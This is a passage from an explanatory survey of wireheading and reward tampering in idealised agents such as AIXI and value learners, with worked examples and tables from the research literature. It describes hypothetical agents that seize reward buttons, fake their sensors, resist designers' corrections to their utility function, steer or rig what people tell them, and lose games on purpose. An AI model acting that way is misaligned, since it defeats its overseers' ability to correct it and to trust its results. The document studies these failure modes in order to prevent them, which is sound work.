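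Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, which an adversary would have to choose, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the copying rule. They study this worst case because AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it is difficult to guarantee that AIXI could learn to predict those actions.

The failure disappears in the copying world if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the missing probability must be the cause. The rescaled predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does, but Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it also learns environments that involve chance. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI would keep predicting that it might be about to die, even though nothing in the copying world threatens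 it.

These results concern action sequences chosen by an adversary. Joint AIXI might never choose such sequences itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also argues that joint AIXI is probably so hard to compute that its own interaction with a simple environment could fall outside the hypotheses it considers. It would then still have no correct hypothesis about a world that contains it.

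Reflective AIXI, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids this problem. It uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device in Kim and Lee's proof, to put the agent on the same level of computability as the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer could approximate such an agent, and its guesses would improve the longer it ran. The main limitation is that reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no obvious use for a faster computer, so it is unclear how it would treat chances to improve itself. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and chooses each action by predicting how it will behave afterwards.

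Both designs still maximise reward, so they have the same reason as AIXI to seize the reward button. If such an agent could also represent its own memory and program, it could plan to tamper with those too.

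## Replacing the reward with a utility function

In 2011 Dewey proposed removing the sum of rewards from the agent's formula. His observation-utility maximiser plans as AIXI does, but scores possible futures with its current utility function.

### One change to the formula

If W stands for the last sum in AIXI's formula, the total weight of the programs that fit a history, AIXI chooses its next action like this:

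aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] W

The observation-utility maximiser chooses like this:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [u(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ)] W

The formula differs from AIXI's only in the square brackets, where the utility function u (lowercase to distinguish it from the universal machine U) scores the whole history of actions and inputs. The agent may still receive the reward r, but only as one more observation, like a thermometer reading. If the designers define u as the sum of the rewards, the agent is AIXI again, so a utility function can express any goal that a reward can.

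Suppose the can-collecting robot again has 100 steps left and a 90% chance of success if it tries to seize the button. By honest work it clears an average of 0.6 cans a step and earns one press for each, and u counts the cans it clears. The robot's plans then have these scores:

| Plan | Expected presses | Expected cans cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 60 | 60 |
| Seize the button and hold it down | 88.2 | 0 |
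| Seize the button, wedge it down and go back to work | 88.2 | 52.9 |

A robot that maximises presses will seize the button, but one that maximises cans will work honestly, because even under the third plan it would lose two steps of work and run a 10% risk of being locked away.

The function u is also code in the robot's computer, so the robot might seem to have as much reason to tamper with u as it had to seize the button. Dewey considered three forms of tampering: changing the function, the robot's memories, or its sensors.

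### Changing the function

Suppose the robot could replace u with a function that gives every history the highest possible score. Dewey argues that the robot would evaluate this plan with its current function. That function counts cans, and the plan would score poorly because the robot would have no reason to clear any after the change.

This answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to find good moves, but a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The paper compares three kinds of agent in this position.

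The can-collecting robot can illustrate all three. Suppose it can rewrite its function while it works, at no cost, so that every step scores 1, and that it would clear no more cans after the present step. With 100 steps left, the three agents give these scores to the two plans:

| Kind of agent | How it scores the future | Leave u alone | Rewrite u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | With the function it will have at each later step | 60 | 100 |
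| Ignorant | With its present function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | With its present function, predicting how the rewritten robot would act | 60 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such a change, so it might make one by accident, much as AIXI might pull a lever that replaces its program. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by the original function. Hibbard had already proved that such an agent would not modify itself, but that proof, unlike the newer one, assumes that the agent changes only for a strict improvement.

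The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. Unfortunately, it also implies that a realistic robot will try to prevent its designers from correcting a mistake in u. If they forgot to exclude full cans from the count, for example, it will resist the fix because a corrected robot would clear fewer cans by the present count. The robot may also stop itself from exploring at random, because random actions usually lower its expected score.

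### Changing memories and sensors

The robot could also edit its records to say that it had cleared a thousand cans. This would fool its future self, but the present robot scores the history it expects to happen, which would not include clearing those cans. The edit would probably lower the score, since a robot that remembered clearing every desk might stop looking for cans. However, AIXI's formula treats the agent's record of the past as exactly right, so this reasoning applies only to an agent that can represent damage to its own memory.

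Sensors are harder, because u takes their readings as input. Suppose u counts the cans that the camera shows falling into the bin. The robot could spend five steps mounting a small screen in front of its camera, and the camera would then show a can falling at every step. That plan scores 95, compared with 60 for putting real cans in the bin.

Dewey replied that a properly designed function would account for the reliability of the sensors. The history includes the robot's own actions, so it contains evidence that the robot put up the screen. The function could then give later images no credit, so the plan would score 0. A function of the latest image alone could not do this.

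However, the designers would have to anticipate every kind of tampering. The robot might persuade a visitor to put up the screen, or park itself in front of a television. Alex Mennen objected in a 2012 forum post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, that a utility function over histories still depends only on what the agent can see. Such a function could assign low utility to actions that look like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the rule.

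A utility function without such flaws often exists. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a utility function can be defined that gives credit only to histories in which the agent has followed that policy exactly. But designers would have to write down the policy to specify this function, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the agent to find it.

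### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's solution is to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to learn a model of the world, then applies the utility function to that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are in his model of the world. If he watches a film, the images change his beliefs about the story but not about the dogs.

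The model is a program with internal states, such as the positions of cans in an office. The agent usually can't be certain of these states, so it averages over the possibilities:

u(history) = Σ(possible internal states) probability of those states given the history × utility of those states and the history

One of Hibbard's two worked examples shows why such an agent would avoid the delusion box. A switch is set to a random position every four steps and stays there in between. At each step, the agent predicts the switch's next position and scores 1 if it is correct. While it watches the switch, it can be sure of three predictions in four and must guess the other, so it averages 0.875. It could also use the delusion box to choose what it sees.

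Because u compares the prediction with the position of the switch in the learned model, the agent needs accurate observations to score well. If it used the box, it would lose track of the switch and be right only half the time, so its average score would fall from 0.875 to 0.5. If u instead compared the prediction with what the agent saw, the agent could use the box to score 1 every time.

Hibbard points out an exception for worlds where nothing happens by chance. An agent that has learned an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without looking, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensors clear. It would gain nothing from the delusion box either. Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the idea with examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

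Mennen proposed a version for AIXI that applies the utility function directly to the programs in the formula. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent observes it. The new formula moves the square brackets inside the last sum, so that each program gets its own score:

Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁…oₘ) [u(q, a₁…aₘ)] 2^−ℓ(q)

Suppose the robot considers putting up the screen, and two programs predict the images it would see. One, with 99% of the weight, describes an office where the cans stay on the desks. The other, with 1%, describes an office where a can really falls into the bin at every step. The plan is worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 95 = 0.95, far less than actually putting cans in the bin. Both programs predict the same images, but the score now depends on whether the cans reach the bin in the office each program describes.

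*Save the princess*, a 2013 forum discussion, includes the objection that this works only if one of the programs correctly describes the world. In a world at least as hard to compute as the agent, AIXI's programs could still predict its observations as well as any computable method. But none of them would simulate the true state of the world, so the utility function could not be applied to the real cans. An agent that maximises reward needs only good predictions of its inputs, while one that maximises this utility function also needs correct hypotheses about the world that produces them.

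### Planning with the current reward function

The 2021 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to systems that get their reward from a reward function. At each step, the agent predicts where its plans would lead and scores those futures with its current reward function. The paper credits this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code.

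The paper analyses such agents with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it is maximising, and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can influence what. The agent can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward, though such a chain does not guarantee the incentive.

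Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the state of the world after it, F₂ the reward function at that point and R₂ the resulting reward. For an ordinary reward maximiser, the diagram contains two chains:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the robot clears a can, and the reward function gives it credit for a tidier office.
- A₁ → F₂ → R₂: the robot changes the reward function, and the new function gives it more reward for the same office.

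If the agent scores the future with its current function, F₁, the second chain disappears, because F₁ was in place before the agent acted and A₁ can't influence it. But a longer chain remains, A₁ → F₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the next reward function, F₂, affects the agent's next action, A₂.

The realistic agent takes this longer chain into account, so it will try to preserve its reward function to keep its later actions serving its present goal. An agent can instead plan as though its current function will determine all its later actions, even though it may not. This also removes the longer chain from its planning, so the agent has no incentive to change its reward function or to protect it.

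A small grid of tiles illustrates the difference. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on other tiles. The best policies for the three designs are:

| Design | What the agent does |
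|---|---|
| Maximise the reward it will receive | Make both rocks and diamonds count, then collect both |
| Use the current function and allow for later changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Use the current function and ignore later changes to it | Let the user correct the function, then collect diamonds |

Only the third agent does what the designers want, but it plans like the ignorant agent, so it too might damage itself by accident. The paper accepts this trade-off and says the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

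The proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, without giving credit for the scores a later reward function assigns.

None of this stops an agent from giving its reward function false information. The paper's example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The paper proposes Hibbard's solution of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. If the agent also plans as though the way it forms beliefs won't change, it has no incentive to tamper with that either.

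The reward function must then interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the office is tidy as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second.

### AIXI with other utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (updated December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter worked out the mathematics of AIXI with a general utility function. They were motivated partly by the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. Their agent keeps the universal prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over whole histories, which may be infinite.

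Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can ring a bell once, and ringing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Ringing it is worth 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, and waiting one more step is always better. But an agent that waits forever gets 0. Mennen's post contains essentially the same example.

Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that the gap between the best and worst values a history could still end up with must shrink to zero as the history gets longer. The bell's utility function is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, it could still get almost 1 or nothing. A discounted sum of rewards does meet the requirement. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an endless history is worth at most 10, and after 50 steps the remaining rewards can change its value by only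 about 0.05. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to interpret the missing probability in AIXI's predictions. If it is the chance of death, the designers must assign a utility to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest that the missing probability might instead represent ignorance about what happens next. Under that reading, their agent assumes the worst continuation and chooses the policy that does best in that case.

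Their example of a perilous environment shows how much this can matter. At each step, the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2, but each risky action has a 50% chance of ending its inputs. The rewards are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the inputs end because the agent dies, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If the agent instead doesn't know what follows, the worst it can assume is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the environment has no smaller reward. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it over the safe one.

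The two interpretations also differ in how hard the values are to compute. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and approach the true value, though we may not know how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, the value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable when missing probability means ignorance. When missing probability means death, the value may not be lower semicomputable, for instance if some rewards are negative. For ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give the same values.

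This doesn't make AIXI something a computer could run, and Wyeth and Hutter say it doesn't directly improve earlier results on approximating AIXI. They also leave the choice of utility function to the user. Since that function scores histories of actions and observations, their agent can still have an incentive to fake its observations by putting a screen in front of its camera.

### Writing the function

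*Universal agents and utility functions* describes specifying a utility function as "strictly harder" than supplying rewards, because the function has to be known in advance. The programmers must assign a value to every possible history before the robot starts, whereas with a reward button they can wait until the robot does something and then decide whether they like it.

Even a very simple camera makes this difficult. One with 10 × 10 black or white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ different images, and a history may contain thousands of images. The designers need a rule that picks out the histories in which a can was really cleared, including histories unlike any they have seen.

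A function of the agent's model could use more natural terms, such as cans and desks. But the agent learns the model after the designers have written the function, so they can't know how the model will represent those things. Hibbard suggests that they supply descriptions for the agent to match to parts of its model. To make an agent care about John Smith's health, for example, they might give it his name, address and photograph. Hibbard admits that the descriptions may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

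A wrong match could be worse. If the description of a can consists of photographs, it may also fit a picture of a can. Hibbard's 2001 proposal about happy faces had the same weakness.

### Does wireheading vanish?

Replacing the reward with a utility function solves the problem of the reward button itself. An agent that maximises the number of cans it clears has no use for button presses, however capable it becomes, unless they help it clear more cans. The designers don't need to hide the button or punish the agent for touching it. A realistic agent also has no reason to replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy.

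When the utility function relies on sensors, the result depends on how well it estimates their reliability. Suppose u weights each can the camera shows by the probability that the image is genuine, and that this probability is 0.99 for ordinary images. Honest work is then worth 59.4. The screen shows 95 cans, so using it scores higher if u assigns its images a probability above about 0.63. If the screen can show ten cans at every step, a probability above about 0.06 is enough. A function that assigns the screen's images a low probability of being genuine can therefore still favour the screen, unless the designers also limit how much one image can be worth.

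A model-based agent does better here because it decides before it puts up the screen, while its camera still works. Its model predicts that the images will be false, so they add nothing to the plan's score. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a poor one would have simpler problems. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

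That reply is fair for an agent whose errors are random. But an agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score will tend to pick ones its model overrates. An error that makes a useless plan look excellent is therefore more likely to affect its behaviour than one that makes a good plan look bad.

Even a perfect model wouldn't help if the utility function were wrong. Suppose its description of a can also fits a picture of one. The robot could then put up its screen and give itself full credit for the pictures, even though it knows what they are. The office would be no tidier than if the robot had seized the button. Even with a correct description of cans, the robot could tip out the bin and clear the same cans again.

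*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* likewise leaves open how to specify a good reward function. Dewey thought designers might not have to write the utility function themselves if the agent could start out uncertain about it and learn it from evidence.

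## Learning the values from evidence

Dewey's value learner plans the same way as his observation-utility maximiser, but it starts with many candidate utility functions instead of one. The programmers can still have a button, although pressing it adds nothing to the agent's score. A press only helps the agent work out which candidate is right, much as a thermometer reading helps it work out the temperature.

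### A press as evidence

The designers supply a pool of utility functions and a rule, P(u | history), which gives the probability that each function u is the right one after any possible history. If W is again the total weight of the programs that fit a history, the value learner chooses its next action like this:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [Σ(u) P(u | a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ) × u(a₁o₁r₁ … aₘoₘrₘ)] W

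The square brackets now hold an average of the candidates' scores for the whole history, with each candidate weighted by its probability at the end of that history. The rule P therefore determines what the agent treats as evidence about values.

Suppose the can-collecting robot finds ten half-full cans on people's desks in the evening. One candidate, "clear", gives 1 for each of these cans that the robot clears, and the other, "keep", gives −1. The robot starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The programmers press the button whenever the robot clears a can they wanted cleared, and at no other time, and the rule interprets their presses correctly. The robot's plans are worth:

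- leave all ten cans: 0
- clear all ten without waiting for a response: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- clear one, see whether anybody presses the button, then decide about the rest: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6

The robot therefore clears one can and waits. It could press the button itself, but if the rule counts only the programmers' presses as evidence, its own press changes no probabilities, so clearing all ten cans and pressing the button is still worth 2.

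The result changes if the designers carelessly write a rule that counts every press as evidence for "clear". The robot can then clear all ten cans and press the button itself. "Clear" then has a probability of 1, so the plan scores 10, and the robot prefers it to finding out what people want.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, argues that it doesn't permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent's utility function changes through an abstract process rather than a physical one. That is true of the rule P, which the formula keeps fixed, but the evidence that goes into the rule still arrives through buttons and cameras that the agent can interfere with.

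The formula uses the probabilities that the agent will have at the end of each history. An agent that used its present probabilities might refuse to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with an agent that doesn't know whether it is supposed to bake cakes or kill people. It thinks each is equally likely, can ask which is right, and has time to bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its present probabilities. If it asks and does as it is told, the result is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 under the same probabilities, so it doesn't ask. Under the probabilities it will have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so an agent that uses those probabilities asks.

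### Value reinforcement learning

Dewey's designers would have to foresee every way of faking a press and write a rule that ignores it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, that makes such a list unnecessary. They separate four things that people usually call the reward or the goal:

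| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True utility function, u* | The function the agent should maximise, which it doesn't know |
| Inner reward, ř = u*(s) | The true utility of the state s, as judged by a person or program |
| Delusion function, d | What any tampering does to the reward before the agent receives it |
| Observed reward, r = d(ř) | The number the agent receives |

If the sensor works, d leaves the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged the sensor to read 1, d turns every inner reward into 1.

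Their example is a chess agent that is unsure what its designers want. One candidate, u₁, gives −1 for a lost game, and the other, u₂, gives 1. Both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent correctly assigns u₁ the higher probability, 2/3.

An unconstrained agent will lose on purpose and rig its sensor to read 1. Only u₂ gives 1 for a lost game, so the agent becomes certain that u₂ is right, and under u₂ it has done perfectly. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained learner of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so treating the reward as evidence does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper.

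The constraint compares two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true value of s. The agent calculates C(r | s) by adding the probabilities of all the candidates that give s the value r. It may take an action only if B and C agree in every state the action could lead to.

After a lost game, C gives a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the sensor works, B gives the same probabilities. If the agent has rigged the sensor, B gives a probability of 1 to a reward of 1. This doesn't match C, so the agent isn't allowed to rig the sensor. The designers didn't have to explain what a sensor is or how an agent might tamper with one.

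Everitt and Hutter's theorem states that, for any action the constraint allows, the value simplifies to:

V(a) = Σ(s) B(s | a) Σ(u) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward no longer enters the calculation, so the agent judges an action by the states it leads to and by how likely each candidate already is. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than the neutral position's 0.

The proof works because the agent can't expect an allowed action to shift its beliefs about values in a particular direction. With a working sensor, a lost game has a 2/3 chance of convincing the agent of u₁ and a 1/3 chance of convincing it of u₂, so the average probability of u₁ afterwards is still 2/3. The agent still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk: you learn about the milk when you see it, not when you decide to look. Tampering is like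 holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look.

They also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The problem had ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could move straight to any state. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value learner to the states where the sensor worked. This confirms that the calculation works when an agent can compute both sets of beliefs exactly, but the toy agents did not have to discover how tampering works.

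The theorem's usefulness depends on three assumptions: at least one action satisfies the constraint, the sensor works unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, and B and C agree in every state where the sensor works. The third is the hardest to arrange. Designers could work out C from B using states they know to be free of tampering, but they would need at least as many such states as the number of candidate functions divided by the number of possible rewards. Two such states were enough in the experiment, while a million candidates and seven possible rewards would require at least 143,000.

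Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if B and C agree only approximately. The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward, but the programmers with the button want an agent that learns over months.

### Feedback from somewhere else

A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when an agent can learn the true rewards if some of the rewards it observes are wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor.

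They prove that no agent can do well if any reward might be wrong in any way. Every possible world has a mirror world that looks identical to the agent, but in which a true reward of 1 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 0.1, and so on. An agent that earns an average of 0.9 a step in one world earns 0.1 in the other. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the false one.

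Everitt and colleagues find worlds in which two kinds of agent fail almost completely, even under the natural assumptions that only a few states have false rewards and that good states are common. One agent maximises the reward it observes, while the other, like a value learner, treats that reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. If 100 states could have false rewards, each agent can end up earning 0.99 less per step than an agent that knew the true reward.

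The second agent fails because it can learn a state's reward only by being in that state. All its evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited, and it has no other evidence to contradict the sensor's reading. The agent may know that a few of its readings are false, but it can't tell which ones, so it goes wherever the reading is highest.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask someone whether it should be in the shower. Suppose it can ask about the shower from the kitchen, the office and the shower itself, and at most one of these places garbles the answers. If it hears "worth 0" in the kitchen and the office but "worth 1" in the shower, it can conclude that the shower is worth 0.

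Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If at most q states give false feedback, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, the correct ones always outnumber the false ones. If up to ten states give false feedback, for example, 21 reports about each state are enough.

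Different sources of feedback meet this condition to different degrees. A robot can hear a story about almost any situation while in almost any place, and people can evaluate recordings of its behaviour once it is back in a laboratory they have made safe. Watching what people do is less reliable, because a person's action mostly gives evidence about the states that person can reach next. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent always misreads a person's action in one state, wrongly concludes that the person wants to be there, and gets no evidence from anywhere else to correct the mistake.

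The programmers could therefore improve on the button by judging the robot's day from recordings, away from the office where the robot works. But the theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that its actions can't change which states give false feedback. A delusion box breaks both assumptions. A robot that took over the laboratory as well could make all the reports false in the same way, and a majority vote would give the wrong answer.

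### Changing what people want

An agent with perfectly reliable feedback might still change the people who provide it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences could be motivated to hand it out, since supplying the drug is easier than satisfying everything people want now. The sensors would all be accurate, and people would sincerely approve of the result.

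Whether the agent does this depends on which preferences its utility function refers to. The drug scores very well if the function judges each future by what people will want in that future, but badly if it judges every future by what people want today, because hardly anybody today wants to become an addict. But an agent that uses only today's preferences would also ignore people who later changed their minds for good reasons. For example, the programmers may want all half-full cans left alone until they learn that old ones attract mice. A designer who wants the agent to respect this change, but not the one caused by the drug, needs a rule for telling good influences from bad ones.

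The influence could also be much subtler than a drug. According to Armstrong, an agent that learns by asking questions could get the answers it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using ambiguous words or asking leading questions. The agent could also pick the example that supports the generalisation it wants, because philosophers have found that people make quite different judgements about two very similar ways of sacrificing one person to save several.

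### Steering the learning process

An agent can steer what it learns without deceiving anybody. In another version of Armstrong's example, the agent still gives cakes and deaths a probability of 0.5 each, but it has worked out that the answer will be "cake" if it asks. Asking would make it certain that cakes are right, and it could then score 1 by baking one cake. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5, and causing three deaths has an expected score of 1.5. It therefore avoids the question, even though it uses its future probabilities as Dewey's formula requires. If cakes were the easier option, it would try just as hard to get somebody to say "cake".

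This can't happen with ordinary beliefs about facts. By Bayes' rule, an agent that knows tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes that beliefs about values should obey the same principle, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a:

expected probability that u is right after a = probability that u is right now

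An agent that obeyed this principle would already be certain that cakes are right, and it would gain nothing by not asking.

Armstrong then shows that the principle needs strengthening. Suppose the agent will soon find out which option is easy (worth 3 points) and which is hard (worth 1). If it asks about values, a reliable source will say that the hard option is right. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the hard option, so asking doesn't change the expected probability of either being right. But asking lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it prefers not to know. To prevent this, the principle must also hold given any fact, such as "cakes are hard". Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys the stronger principle, and suspects that it might be too strict to be useful.

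### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into a classification. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor brings a reward of 1 if medicine is. What the child can do by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say:

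| What the child believes | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None, because both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | Changes the answer if they disagree, but not the odds of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
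| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because it would get 9 instead of the 1 it would get after asking its father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning is unriggable never accepts a sure loss of this kind. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a loss if its reward functions were suitably relabelled.

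However, an agent can still manipulate unriggable learning. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. The probability of "White should win" is one half whether or not it does this, so the learning is unriggable. The agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

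Armstrong's stronger principle would forbid the swap because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability of "white should win" from 1 to 0.

Uninfluenceable learning rules out steering altogether. Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't change. The agent can then act to discover those facts, but it can't alter what they imply about its goal. The designers still have to choose the right facts, because an agent could learn a bad goal through a process it can't influence.

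Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, an agent might be told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write on a piece of paper and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the paper itself. If the instruction refers instead to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, forging the paper achieves nothing, because the forgery contains no information about what they would have written.

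Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this in a grid of 4 × 3 tiles. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move cost 0.1. The counterfactual learner took the right career to be the one its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. The ordinary learner accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and gave each career a probability of one half if it asked neither. The table gives the average reward by the mother's standard:

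| What the agents know in advance | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
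| The parents agree, but the agents don't know on which career | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict exactly what both parents would say. As long as it doesn't ask, it still gives banking a probability of one half, so it calculates the money's value as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

The counterfactual learner does well partly because the experimenters told it whose answer counts and gave it a world where it could work out that answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that in reality "asking" and "parent" would need definitions. They also say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to rule out steering must therefore decide much in advance and give up some of the flexibility that made the button attractive.

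Armstrong's 2015 paper offers another approach, which is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When people tell it to switch from a utility function u to another function v, its score becomes:

v − (expected v after switching) + (expected u without switching)

If the robot expects to score 60 with its present function and 20 with the new one, its expected score after the switch is 20 − 20 + 60 = 60. It gains nothing by resisting or causing the change. But it also has no reason to look for information about what people want, or to protect the mechanism through which they correct it. The robot would also sacrifice anything it may value after the switch for a tiny gain now, a drawback Armstrong accepts.

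### Whose values, and which ones?

All these designs assume that the agent can identify its programmers and infer their values from their actions. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could reliably pick out the humans in its world. Recognition that is usually right isn't enough, because the agent might find or build something much easier to please that the recogniser classifies as human.

Even if the agent identifies the right person, it can't infer that person's values from their behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the person's way of turning wants into actions. A programmer who presses the button whenever the robot clears a can may want cans cleared and be good at getting what they want. But someone who hates to see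 cans cleared and always acts against their own preferences would press the button at the same times, and so would someone who has no preferences and simply presses buttons.

More observation can't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same presses. Mindermann and Armstrong show that favouring shorter explanations, as AIXI does, doesn't help either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra bits, and the explanation without preferences is among the simplest. A realistic account of somebody's wants and weaknesses is longer. They conclude that designers must add assumptions about how people's actions relate to their values, and that observation alone can't provide them. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, and often agree about who is being irrational.

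### Stable pointers to value

Demski calls the missing ingredient a stable pointer to value. A pointer is an indirect reference, such as "whatever the programmers want". It is stable if an agent that follows it has no incentive to tamper with what it refers to. The reward button and a reward box inside the agent are both unstable pointers. Demski and Garrabrant summarise the pattern as "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." A value learner moves the pointer to the people themselves, but the drug example shows that it can still be unstable.

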